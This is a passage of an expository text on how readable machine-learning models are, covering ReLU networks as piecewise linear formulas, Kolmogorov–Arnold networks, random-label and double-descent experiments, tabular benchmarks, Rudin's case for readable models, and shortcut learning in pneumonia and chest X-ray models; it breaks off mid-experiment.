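Some equivalent networks look quite different. For inputs that are never negative,

−max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) + 2max(0, x₁ − x₂)

is the same function as network A. It has three neurons instead of two, and one of them responds to x₁ alone with an output weight of −1. Few readers would recognise the distance between two numbers in it.

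The effect of a weight also depends on the other layers. In network B, x₁ enters both neurons with a weight of 1. While x₁ + x₂ is below 1, only one neuron is on, and the output rises by 1 per unit of x₁. Above 1, the other neuron is on too, and its output weight of −2 makes the output fall by 1 per unit of x₁. In a deeper network, an input reaches the output along many paths. Each path contributes the product of its weights to the slope of the output if every ReLU on the path is on. A network with hidden layers of 4, 16 and 2 neurons has 4 × 16 × 2 = 128 paths from each input to each output, and every weight in its first layer lies on 32 of them.

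### A network as a list of linear formulas

A ReLU network can nevertheless be described exactly using linear formulas like those of a regression. For a given input, some ReLUs are on and the others are off. While that on-off pattern stays the same, each ReLU multiplies its sum by 1 or 0, so the layers combine into one linear formula, as purely linear layers always do.

Inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. When both inputs are between 0 and 1, network A has two regions. Its output is x₁ − x₂ where x₁ is larger and x₂ − x₁ where x₂ is larger. Network B also has two. Its output is x₁ + x₂ where the inputs sum to less than 1 and 2 − x₁ − x₂ where they sum to more. Within a region, the slopes mean the same thing as regression coefficients, but they change at the border.

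Chu, Hu and colleagues turned this into a method called OpenBox in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018). They proved that each region is a convex shape with flat sides, because a linear inequality determines whether each neuron is on or off. Their program runs the training examples through the network one at a time and records the on-off pattern. For each new pattern, it computes the region's formula and the inequalities that bound the region.

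The list of formulas is short only for tiny networks. One network the researchers examined had two inputs and hidden layers of 4, 16 and 2 neurons. Its 22 hidden neurons have 2²², or about 4.2 million, conceivable patterns. Most cannot occur, because the state of one layer constrains the next, and the researchers report 266 for a training set of 20,000 points. The 266 corresponding formulas, each with an intercept and two slopes, still contain 798 numbers, while the network has 132 parameters. Another network, with ten hidden neurons, distinguished ankle boots from bags in pictures of 784 pixels, and the researchers report 78 patterns for it. Writing out one formula for each pattern, with 785 numbers apiece, takes 61,230 numbers, while the network has 6,304 parameters. Describing the borders of the regions would take still more numbers.

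Larger networks can have too many regions to list completely. A single layer of 100 neurons with 784 pixels as input can have 2¹⁰⁰ regions, about 10³⁰. Each training example falls into only one region, so the training set covers a tiny share of them, and a new picture may fall into a region that is not yet on the list. OpenBox then computes the missing formula, which is exact for that picture but reveals little about the rest. Chu and colleagues found that about half of the test images they sampled had exactly the same formula as their nearest neighbour.

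A single formula can also be hard to read. The researchers drew the 784 coefficients as pictures. For boots and bags, they found the network's picture as clear as a linear classifier's, with the heel and ankle of the boot standing out. Coats and pullovers are harder to tell apart. The network classified 86.8 per cent of those test images correctly, against 83.9 per cent for the linear classifier, but the researchers described its coefficients as cluttered. Constraining the weights to be non-negative and mostly zero during training gave clearer pictures at almost the same accuracy, 86.7 per cent. The researchers judged clarity by eye, and each picture showed only the region that held the most images.

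A function can have a short description even when its list of formulas is long. Telgarsky's sawtooth with 40 ReLUs has more than a million linear regions, yet "fold the interval in half twenty times" describes it completely. A reader who has only the list of formulas must find such a pattern on their own.

### When a regression is unreadable too

Lipton denies that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks. He separates several meanings of "interpretable". People may call a model transparent because they can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, because each part has an intuitive meaning, or because they understand the training procedure. He agrees that linear models have the advantage in the last sense, since their training provably reaches a unique solution.

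The other two meanings do not always favour regression. A linear model with 5,000 inputs needs 5,000 multiplications for one prediction. At five seconds each, these would take a person almost seven hours, whereas the same person could evaluate network A mentally. A linear model's inputs may also mean little by themselves. Networks often work on raw measurements, but a linear model may need elaborate hand-made columns to reach similar accuracy. The product x₁x₂ is a simple example of such a column. To interpret one coefficient, a reader then has to consider every other column that contains the same input.

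Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Lipton mentions that the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the regression also includes factors such as old age. Invented figures for 2,000 people show how this happens.

| Flu cases | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 4 of 200 (2%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| 65 and over | 136 of 800 (17%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
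| Everyone | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

A regression of flu on vaccination alone gives a coefficient of +0.06, because flu is 6 percentage points more common among the vaccinated. Adding an indicator for being 65 or over changes the coefficient to −0.03, because within each age group flu is 3 points less common among the vaccinated. Both calculations are correct. The first compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people of all ages, and most of the vaccinated are old. The second compares people in the same age group, so it comes closer to the effect of the vaccine, but another omitted cause, such as a weak immune system, could shift the coefficient again.

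Räz replies that readability is still a meaningful notion despite such cases. He asks only whether a person understands the function a model computes, not whether that function matches the world. In this sense, the two vaccination regressions are equally readable, because each coefficient is exactly the change in that model's prediction. But reading either coefficient as a fact about vaccines requires further assumptions, and many people use regressions to learn such facts.

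He grants that a linear model becomes harder to understand as it gains inputs, but this is true of every model. Readability, on his account, is a matter of degree. It decreases with the number of inputs, the size of the model, the irregularity of each input's effect, and the strength of the interactions between inputs, all of which are high in deep networks.

A decision tree is readable in a different way from a linear formula. It predicts by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, and a small tree is easy to follow even though its output changes abruptly. For the staircase light, the tree asks whether x₁ is above 0.5, then whether x₂ is, and gives one of four answers. Unlike a linear formula, a tree can behave in one region in a way that gives no hint of its behaviour in the next. A large tree can match any finite data set, but it is then as unreadable as the data. Trees can also be hard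 to fit. The standard method picks the question that lowers the loss most at each step, but on the four points, no single question lowers it at all.

### Predicting and explaining

Whether an unreadable model is a problem depends on what people want from it. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, described two groups of statisticians. One group assumes a form for the process that produced the data, such as a linear rule plus noise, and draws conclusions from the fitted parameters. The other treats the process as unknown and judges a model by its predictions on new cases. Breiman thought his profession relied too heavily on assumed forms. Conclusions drawn from the parameters describe the model, and they may be wrong about nature if the model fits it badly, as with the two zero slopes for the staircase light.

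He added that readable models may conflict with one another. An analyst who wants the best regression on five of 30 candidate predictors has 142,506 possible sets to choose from. Many of the resulting regressions may have nearly the same error but differ in which predictors appear important. The choice among equally accurate models matters once conditions change or someone acts on the explanation. Breiman preferred to find an accurate model first and then extract information from it.

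Shmueli (2010) argued in *To Explain or to Predict?* that explanation and prediction are different goals that call for different models. A barometer reading helps predict a storm, but moving the needle does not cause one. The true model can also predict worse than a false one, because estimating its parameters introduces error.

With few examples, a false model can predict better than the true one. Suppose y is 0.1x plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the data are 25 examples in which x is either −1 or 1. The estimated slope has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected squared error of a prediction. Leaving x out of the model is false to how y is produced, but adds only 0.1² = 0.01. With 2,500 examples, the standard error is 0.02, estimation adds only 0.0004, and the true model predicts better. Someone who wants to know whether x has any effect must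 keep it in the model in both cases.

### Additive models

Some researchers, among them Cynthia Rudin, prefer to give a model a readable form from the start instead of explaining an unreadable one afterwards. The oldest such designs relax linear regression a little at a time. A generalized additive model replaces each straight-line term with a curve:

f(x) = α + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n).

A common fitting method adjusts one curve at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the curves stop changing. The analyst can then plot each curve separately. Raising an input from 2 to 3 may have a different effect from raising it from 7 to 8, but neither effect depends on the other inputs.

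However, an additive model cannot represent interactions. With two inputs, f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) always equals f(1, 0) + f(0, 1), because both sums contain the same four curve values. For the staircase light, the first sum should be 0 and the second 2, so no choice of curves can fit all four points, and the best fit is again 0.5 everywhere.

A related method, multivariate adaptive regression splines, allows products of ReLU-shaped terms. Räz explains that the analyst can group the terms by the inputs they contain, then plot the one-input parts as curves and the two-input parts as surfaces. The model can include −2x₁x₂, so it can fit the light exactly. Terms with three or more inputs are harder to picture. The analyst also has to decide how many terms to keep, and there is no single theoretically correct number.

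### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

*KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which handle interactions by stacking layers of curves. Each connection has its own learned curve instead of a weight, and the neurons only add. The staircase light needs three curves: x₁ for one input, −x₂ for the other, and a V-shaped curve applied to their sum. The result is network A, and a person can see how it works from plots of the curves.

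The design is named after Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold's theorem that sums and one-input functions are enough to build any continuous function of several inputs on a bounded range. *Singularity Formation* (2026) explains that these one-input functions may be jagged or even fractal, and perhaps impossible to learn in practice. The paper offers more hope for deeper and wider networks of smooth curves, because many functions in science are smooth and combine only a few quantities at a time.

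Networks built from learned curves still have the ambiguities of networks built from weights. Applying a tent-shaped curve to x₁ + x₂ gives network B, which fits the four points equally well. Even a single function can be represented by several sets of plots. For example, adding 5 to the curve for x₁ and shifting the next curve by 5 to compensate leaves the function unchanged. *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (2025) proves that requiring the inner curves to average zero removes such shifts but still allows rescaling. If the outer curve is V-shaped, the signs of both inner curves can also be reversed, so the plot for x₁ may rise or fall without any change in the model's predictions.

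Liu and colleagues reported that Kolmogorov-Arnold networks were more accurate and easier to read than ordinary networks on small scientific tasks. *LabelKAN* (2026), which applies the design to bird communities, describes them as more compact but slower to train. Larger versions are again hard to read because they contain so many curves. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves (2026) built a six-layer language model with roughly ten million parameters and recovered all 884,736 of its curves. Looking at each for ten seconds would take 102 days nonstop. Of the curves, 87.8 per cent were clearly nonlinear and only 0.4 per cent were inactive. Removing the least active 20 to 25 per cent hardly raised the loss, but it left more than 660,000 curves, and ordinary networks tolerated similar pruning. Across ten training runs, the curve-based designs had no consistent advantage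 on language benchmarks.

### A readable first layer

In *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, Tan, Liu and Lin (2026) make only the first part of a network readable. Their design, DeepIn, computes g(Bx), where B is a table of weights that turns the inputs into weighted sums, one per row, and g is a deep network that turns those sums into a prediction. During training, penalties push whole rows of B to zero, which removes weighted sums, and whole columns to zero, which removes inputs. The researchers also derived significance tests for the remaining inputs and sums, which provide some of the information that standard errors provide in regression.

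How much this simplifies the network depends on the data. To predict the number of comments on blog posts, DeepIn used on average 11 weighted sums of about 31 inputs, out of 280. For handwritten digits, it kept about 332 sums of 457 pixels, too many to take in at a glance. The abstract reports error reductions of up to 30 per cent, but that figure compares DeepIn with other methods that select inputs. Compared with a plain network, DeepIn reduced the error on the blog data from 0.424 to 0.363. On gene data from 295 samples in an Alzheimer's study, it reduced the error only from 0.431 to 0.416, a difference well within the variation between runs.

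For the staircase light, B could be the single row (1, −1), from which a reader can tell that the prediction depends only on x₁ − x₂. The function g determines whether the prediction rises steadily with that difference or follows a V. Since g would have only one input, a plot of it would show which. The blog model has 11 weighted sums, so its g is an ordinary deep network with 11 inputs, too many to plot in the same way.

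## Training experiments on what networks learn

Researchers can rarely tell what a network has learned by inspecting its weights, but they can change the training data and measure how the network responds. The best-known experiment of this kind replaces the correct labels with meaningless ones.

### Random labels

Zhang and colleagues trained four image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. Two were small versions of the convolutional networks Inception and AlexNet. Neurons in a convolutional network apply one small set of weights to every patch of the picture. The other two were plain networks, one with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons and one with three such layers. The researchers then assigned a random category to every training image and trained the same designs again, without changing the step size or any other setting.

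| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks trained on random labels reproduced those labels almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer than usual. On new pictures they did no better than guessing, which gets 10 per cent right with ten categories, because random labels contain no pattern that could carry over. Networks could even fit labels attached to pictures of pure noise.

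The result also held on the larger ImageNet dataset, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A larger Inception network trained on random labels matched 95.2 per cent of them, and its test accuracy was 0.11 per cent, again the level of guessing. With the true labels, the same network reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on the training photographs and 59.8 per cent on test images.

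Two networks with the same design and number of parameters can therefore both reach 100 per cent accuracy on their training data, while one reaches 86 per cent on test data and the other only 10 per cent. One cannot tell from the fit to the training data alone whether a network has found a usable rule or stored the answers.

The experiment also undermined a standard explanation of why models work on new data. In classical theory, training error and test error stay close together if the model can produce only a limited range of functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that random labels force the test error to be high, so a limited range would have made the training error high too, but it was almost zero. Rademacher complexity, a classical measure of this range, measures how well the best available function can match randomly assigned labels of +1 and −1. It takes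 its largest value for networks that can match any labels, so it can't guarantee that their training and test errors will be close.

Engineers use several methods to reduce overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training examples that do not recur in new ones. They can penalize large weights, as ridge regression does, or add randomly cropped copies of the pictures. Zhang and colleagues used neither method for the results in the table. Using both raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. On ImageNet the full set of methods made a larger difference, raising test accuracy from 59.8 to 77.8 per cent. But the 59.8 per cent reached without them is about 600 times the accuracy of random guessing, so these methods cannot be the main reason that networks generalize.

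The researchers also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the whole training set every time, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. A single network can thus learn a rule from the correct labels and memorise the random ones as exceptions.

### Regular patterns come before noise

If a network can either memorize its examples or learn patterns in them, something must determine which it does. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, studied the order in which networks learn. They trained a network on handwritten digits for a single pass through the data, and repeated this from 100 random starting points. The network classified many digits correctly in nearly every run, and others incorrectly in nearly every run. If it were only memorizing, all the digits should be about equally difficult, so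 the difference suggests that it had learned patterns that some digits fit better than others. When the researchers replaced the digits with noise, the examples were about equally difficult.

They then randomised between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels. Accuracy on held-back examples peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. The learned function also became more complicated. The researchers measured this by searching around each picture for a change of at most 0.3 on the brightness scale of 0 to 255, far too small to see, that would alter the predicted category. Such changes became more common during training, and were also more common in networks trained on noise, whose borders between categories must wind closely among the examples.

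The order of learning gives engineers some control over memorization. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, could greatly slow the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real images. Zhang and colleagues had concluded that networks don't need techniques like dropout to generalize, and this result refines their conclusion by showing that such techniques can still hold back memorization.

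Arpit and colleagues used "memorization" to mean whatever networks do when they train on noise, without defining it independently. They found signs that even networks trained on random labels used some shared patterns. Their evidence comes from small collections of images.

A simpler experiment shows the same preference in functions that are easy to plot. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) trained a ReLU network to reproduce a sum of sine waves with equal amplitudes but different frequencies. The network learned the low-frequency waves early and the high-frequency ones much later. Fitting a wrong label among similar examples is like fitting a high-frequency wave, because the function has to change and change back within a short distance, and gradient descent learns such details late.

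A preference for smooth functions helps only if the right answers vary smoothly. Batterman and Woodward make this point to criticize explanations based only on the network. Brightness in a photograph usually changes slowly within an object and abruptly at its edge, and few photographs show something halfway between a cat and a dog. They argue that such facts about the data make the preference useful, and that the same networks may fail on data without this structure.

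### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* that test error can fall twice as a model grows. It first falls as the model gains enough parameters to capture real patterns, then rises as the model begins to fit accidental patterns in the training data. Statistics textbooks describe this part of the curve, which is U-shaped. The error peaks at about the size where the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again. They named the full curve double descent and called the position of the peak the interpolation threshold.

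One experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits and networks of different sizes whose hidden neurons kept their random initial weights, so only the output weights needed fitting. The worst model had 10,000 hidden neurons, one per example, and was useless as a classifier. Beyond that size, models improved as they grew and eventually outperformed the best of the smaller ones. In an ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits in ten categories, test error peaked near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden neurons.

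The cause of the peak is visible in least squares. With more columns than examples, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the examples exactly. A common choice is the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent reaches it when all coefficients start at zero. Suppose there are 100 examples and the columns contain random numbers drawn independently from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Noise in the labels then adds the following amounts to the expected squared error on new examples.

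| Columns | Error added by noise, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

For p columns and n examples, the formula is p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and n/(p − n − 1) above it. Near 100 columns, only one set of coefficients fits the noisy labels or comes close, and it usually includes huge coefficients whose effects cancel on the training examples but not on other inputs. With 1,000 columns, the regression can fit the noise with many small coefficients.

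The table leaves out the true pattern. With 1,000 equally important columns and 100 examples, the smallest coefficients capture about a tenth of it. Extra columns help overall only if the pattern is concentrated in directions that the data reveal well.

The formula also implies that adding examples can increase the error from noise. With 100 columns, going from 50 examples to 95 raises it from about 1 to almost 24 times the noise variance, because the number of examples gets closer to the threshold, where it equals the number of columns. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this case, where the number of columns stays fixed and the sample grows.

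In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same behaviour in modern networks. They trained versions of an 18-layer image classifier, from very narrow to its standard width, on CIFAR-10 with 15 per cent random labels. Test error peaked at about the width where the networks could first fit the training set. As they trained a single large network for longer, its test error similarly fell, rose and fell again. Some German-to-English translation models did worse when trained on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000.

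To cover all these cases, Nakkiran and colleagues defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples a training procedure can fit with almost no error. They expect peaks in test error when that number is close to the number of training examples. This measure depends on the labels and the length of training as well as the network, so it can account for peaks that a parameter count would miss. They did not specify how close the two numbers must be, and they called the mechanism behind the peaks in deep networks an important open question.

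Double descent matters less in practice than its fame suggests. Nakkiran and colleagues saw it most clearly when they made some training labels random. Without random labels, test error only plateaued on CIFAR-10, though it still peaked on the harder CIFAR-100. The effect mostly disappears if engineers stop training when error on held-out data stops falling, as they often do. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find it.

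*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) cautions that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity. It estimates how many parameters a trained network effectively uses. The estimate kept rising with network size on training data, but on test data it fell once networks were past the size needed to fit the training data exactly. By this measure, the larger networks behaved more simply on new examples.

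### Wilson's case that networks are not exceptional

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older models show all of this behaviour and that older theory explains it. In one example, he fits a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on the coefficients that grows with the power, such as γʲ times the square of the coefficient of xʲ, with γ above 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient on x¹⁰ is penalized 512 times as heavily as an equal one on x. The fitted polynomial is a straight line when the data lie on one, uses higher powers when the data require them, and can still pass through every point of pure noise. He also reproduces the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, a statistical method, instead of a neural network.

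Researchers had found parts of this earlier. Belkin and colleagues reported double descent in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Nakkiran and colleagues fitted a polynomial of degree 1,000 by gradient descent, and it passed through every training point while staying close to the true curve. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits exactly using a form of regression with no penalty, with a test error of 1.2 per cent. After they preprocessed the images, the error halved even though the size of the coefficients rose from about 220 to 390, so small coefficients are only part of the explanation.

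Wilson's general principle is that a model should be able to express almost anything but should prefer simple solutions. He backs it with a theorem. Before seeing the data, give every possible function h a weight P(h), with weights that add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, every function then satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

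Functions with a short description can get a large weight. If a computer file of C bits can specify h, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most about C ln 2 + 2 ln C. With 50,000 training images, zero training error and δ = 0.05, a classifier that compresses to 1,000 bits has a test error of at most 8.4 per cent. One that needs 53 million bits, the normal storage size of the small Inception network, has a limit of about 1,900 per cent, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. A network that has stored 50,000 random labels generally cannot compress below about 166,000 bits, since each label carries 3.3 bits. Its limit is about 107 per cent, so the theorem correctly gives no guarantee about its test error.

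The theorem distinguishes the two cases that the Rademacher measure could not. Zhang and colleagues had written that there was no known precise measure by which such large networks are simple. Wilson replies that compressed size is one. He cites a guarantee of at most 16.6 per cent error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. This bound is higher than the error researchers measure on test images, but low enough to be informative.

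The guarantee applies once training has produced a compressible network, but it is less clear why training produces one. Gradient descent may not be the whole reason. Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew parameters at random until they found a setting with low loss, and these networks also generalized competitively. He suggests that settings that tolerate small changes, and therefore compress well, fill far more of the parameter space than settings that overfit. Why larger networks compress even better is, in his words, "a fascinating open question".

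Wilson still considers neural networks distinctive because they learn their own internal features and because one design works on many kinds of data. Compressibility does not make a network readable. A compressed text file is shorter than the original but harder to read, and a network that fits in a few thousand bits may still follow a rule that nobody can put into words.

### What theory predicts about training

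In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues are optimistic about a theory, but they call present understanding "primitive" and say that engineers found today's training methods largely by trial and error. They think the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information, since anyone who runs the training can record every weight, every neuron's output and every update.

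Researchers see progress mainly in predicting overall quantities. The best-known predictions are scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls as developers add parameters, data and computation. The curve is often close to a power law. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, each doubling of one of these inputs would lower the part of the loss that can still fall by about 7 per cent. Theory also helps engineers choose settings on a small model and carry them over to a large one, which avoids expensive trials at full size.

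Researchers have found that when each step of gradient descent uses the whole training set, the curvature of the loss often rises to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovers there. If the loss along one direction is ½sw², its curvature is s, and each step multiplies w by 1 − ηs. Once s exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is a curvature of 20.

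None of these results gives the rule a particular network follows. A scaling law may predict a language model's average loss before training starts, but not its answer to any one question. Simon and colleagues accept this limit and say that a theory should sacrifice detail for insight. They compare their programme to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks, to biology. They expect the two fields to support each other.

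### Networks against regressions and trees

Whether a network is worth the loss of readability depends on how much better it predicts than regression. For photographs and text, there is little choice but to use a network. But many practical data sets are tables, with one row per patient or customer and columns such as age and blood pressure, and regression is a serious alternative for these.

Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 medical studies in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*. The studies compared logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, with machine learning methods including neural networks, decision trees and random forests. The reviewers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient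 who has the condition than to one who does not. Of the 282 comparisons, they judged 145 to be at low risk of bias. In those, the average difference was zero on a logarithmic scale, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. For a regression with an AUC of 0.75, this interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.78. In the other 137 comparisons, machine learning appeared to be better by 0.34, which would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Much of machine learning's apparent advantage may therefore have come from faulty comparisons.

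The typical study had 1,250 patients and 19 predictors, and a network has little to gain over a regression on such data. If the outcome is a linear function of the 19 predictors plus noise, the error from estimating the 20 parameters is 20/1,229, or 1.6 per cent of the noise variance, by the formula behind the table above. Even a perfect model could remove only that error. A network gains nothing over a regression that already has the right columns. It may also gain nothing when the real pattern is more complicated but the examples are too few or too noisy to reveal it.

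Larger tables often do contain curves and interactions, but for years networks were not the best way to find them. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared methods on 45 data sets, most of them with about 10,000 examples. Models that combine many decision trees outperformed the networks, even after extensive tuning of the networks. The researchers then altered the data to find out why. Smoothing the labels hurt the trees but hardly affected the networks, which suggests that the preference for smooth functions that helps networks with photographs makes them miss abrupt changes in many tables. Removing uninformative columns narrowed the gap. Replacing the columns with weighted sums of them reversed the ranking, because trees depend on columns that are individually meaningful.

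That ranking no longer holds in general. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) described TabPFN, a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table with labelled and unlabelled rows, TabPFN predicts the missing labels without any further change to its parameters. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, the paper reported that it beat combinations of the strongest earlier methods, taking seconds where those methods had hours for tuning. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a continually updated benchmark that began with 51 data sets, found such pretrained networks strongest on small tables. Combinations of trees remained competitive, and other networks matched them when given enough computing time.

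TabPFN is even harder to read than an ordinary network. Its parameters are the same for every table, so the rule it applies to one hospital's patients depends on both the parameters and all the labelled rows.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin argues that people often accept this loss needlessly. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she disputes that accuracy and readability must trade off. She writes that for tables with meaningful columns, simple and complicated methods often perform about equally well once an analyst has prepared the data well. One reason she gives is that if many different models fit a data set about equally well, a readable one is likely to be among them.

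Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial system with a secret formula that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. On data from Florida, a program that searches for short lists of rules found a list that predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check the age, sex and number of prior offences used and point out an error.

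The medical review supports her claim for tables like those it covered. The claim does not hold in general, because combined trees and pretrained networks beat simple models on many tables in the later benchmarks. But any consistent win counts on a leaderboard, however small, and a hospital or court may reasonably give up a small gain in accuracy for a rule that its staff can check. Still, even if a readable model of high accuracy exists, finding it may take too long.

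Unlike a column in a table, a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short rule about pixels has no meaningful inputs to use. Zhang and colleagues reached 83 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a regression on 32,000 randomly generated image features, close to the trained Inception network, but a list of 32,000 coefficients on random features is no more readable than the network. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that show similar parts of training pictures as the reasons for a decision. This makes the last step easier to follow, but a deep network still determines which parts count as similar. No one has written a readable set of rules that can answer questions or translate text nearly as well as a large network.

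## Field studies of accurate models that relied on the wrong thing

Doctors faced the choice between an accurate model and a readable one long before Rudin wrote about it. In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set their AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On a second data set the lead was about 0.02. The project still rejected the networks as too risky for patients and used logistic regression.

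### Asthma and pneumonia

The doubts began with a different model, which searched the data for short if-then rules and was less accurate than the networks but easier to read. One of its rules gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. Asthma actually raises the risk, but the data supported the rule because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. Treatment there was so effective that their death rate was lower than that of pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

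Testing on held-back patients could not expose the problem, because hospitals had treated those patients in the same way. A model that associates asthma with low risk therefore predicts their deaths better than one that does not. The labels recorded who died after treatment, but doctors wanted to know who could safely go without it. A hospital that followed the model would send asthma patients home, withdrawing the care that had kept their risk low.

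The researchers inferred that the networks must have learned the asthma rule, because a weaker method had learned it. Nobody found the rule inside the networks, but the inference is plausible because logistic regression had learned it too, as a negative coefficient for asthma. The researchers could set that coefficient to zero or make it positive. They also knew ways to correct the networks for asthma, such as retraining them without asthma patients. They worried more about patterns they did not know of. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network could then have learned to recommend sending them home.

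Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to one of the original data sets, which has 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The model was additive, with ten extra terms for pairs of inputs, each of which a reader can view as a coloured map. On 4,352 held-back patients its AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a conference talk, reports that the team believed the 1990s network had also learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had known to look for these patterns because the rule-finding program had missed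 them.

The plots also showed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, because the records listed normal rates as zero.

An expert can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it without changing the other 55 terms. The corrected value has to come from medical knowledge, because the data include few asthma patients who went without intensive treatment. Deleting the asthma column and retraining might not be enough, because other inputs, such as wheezing, can carry some of the same information. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves, like regression coefficients, show only correlations.

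### Recognising the hospital in an X-ray

Asthma was a named column that somebody could question, but an image contains a lot of information that nobody chose to include, and some of it may predict the label by accident. Researchers call a pattern a shortcut if it predicts the label in the data at hand but is not what the designers meant the model to use.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for shortcuts in 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers trained a network of about seven million parameters on images from the first two sources. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

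The AUC of 0.931 on the combined test is also suspicious because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH images, so in the combined test a random image with pneumonia probably came from Mount Sinai and a random image without it probably came from the NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

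The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping it out would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 Mount Sinai images came from the emergency department or the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were inverted, so air appeared white. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

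They then tested directly whether a network would use a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and with the same overall rate of pneumonia, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

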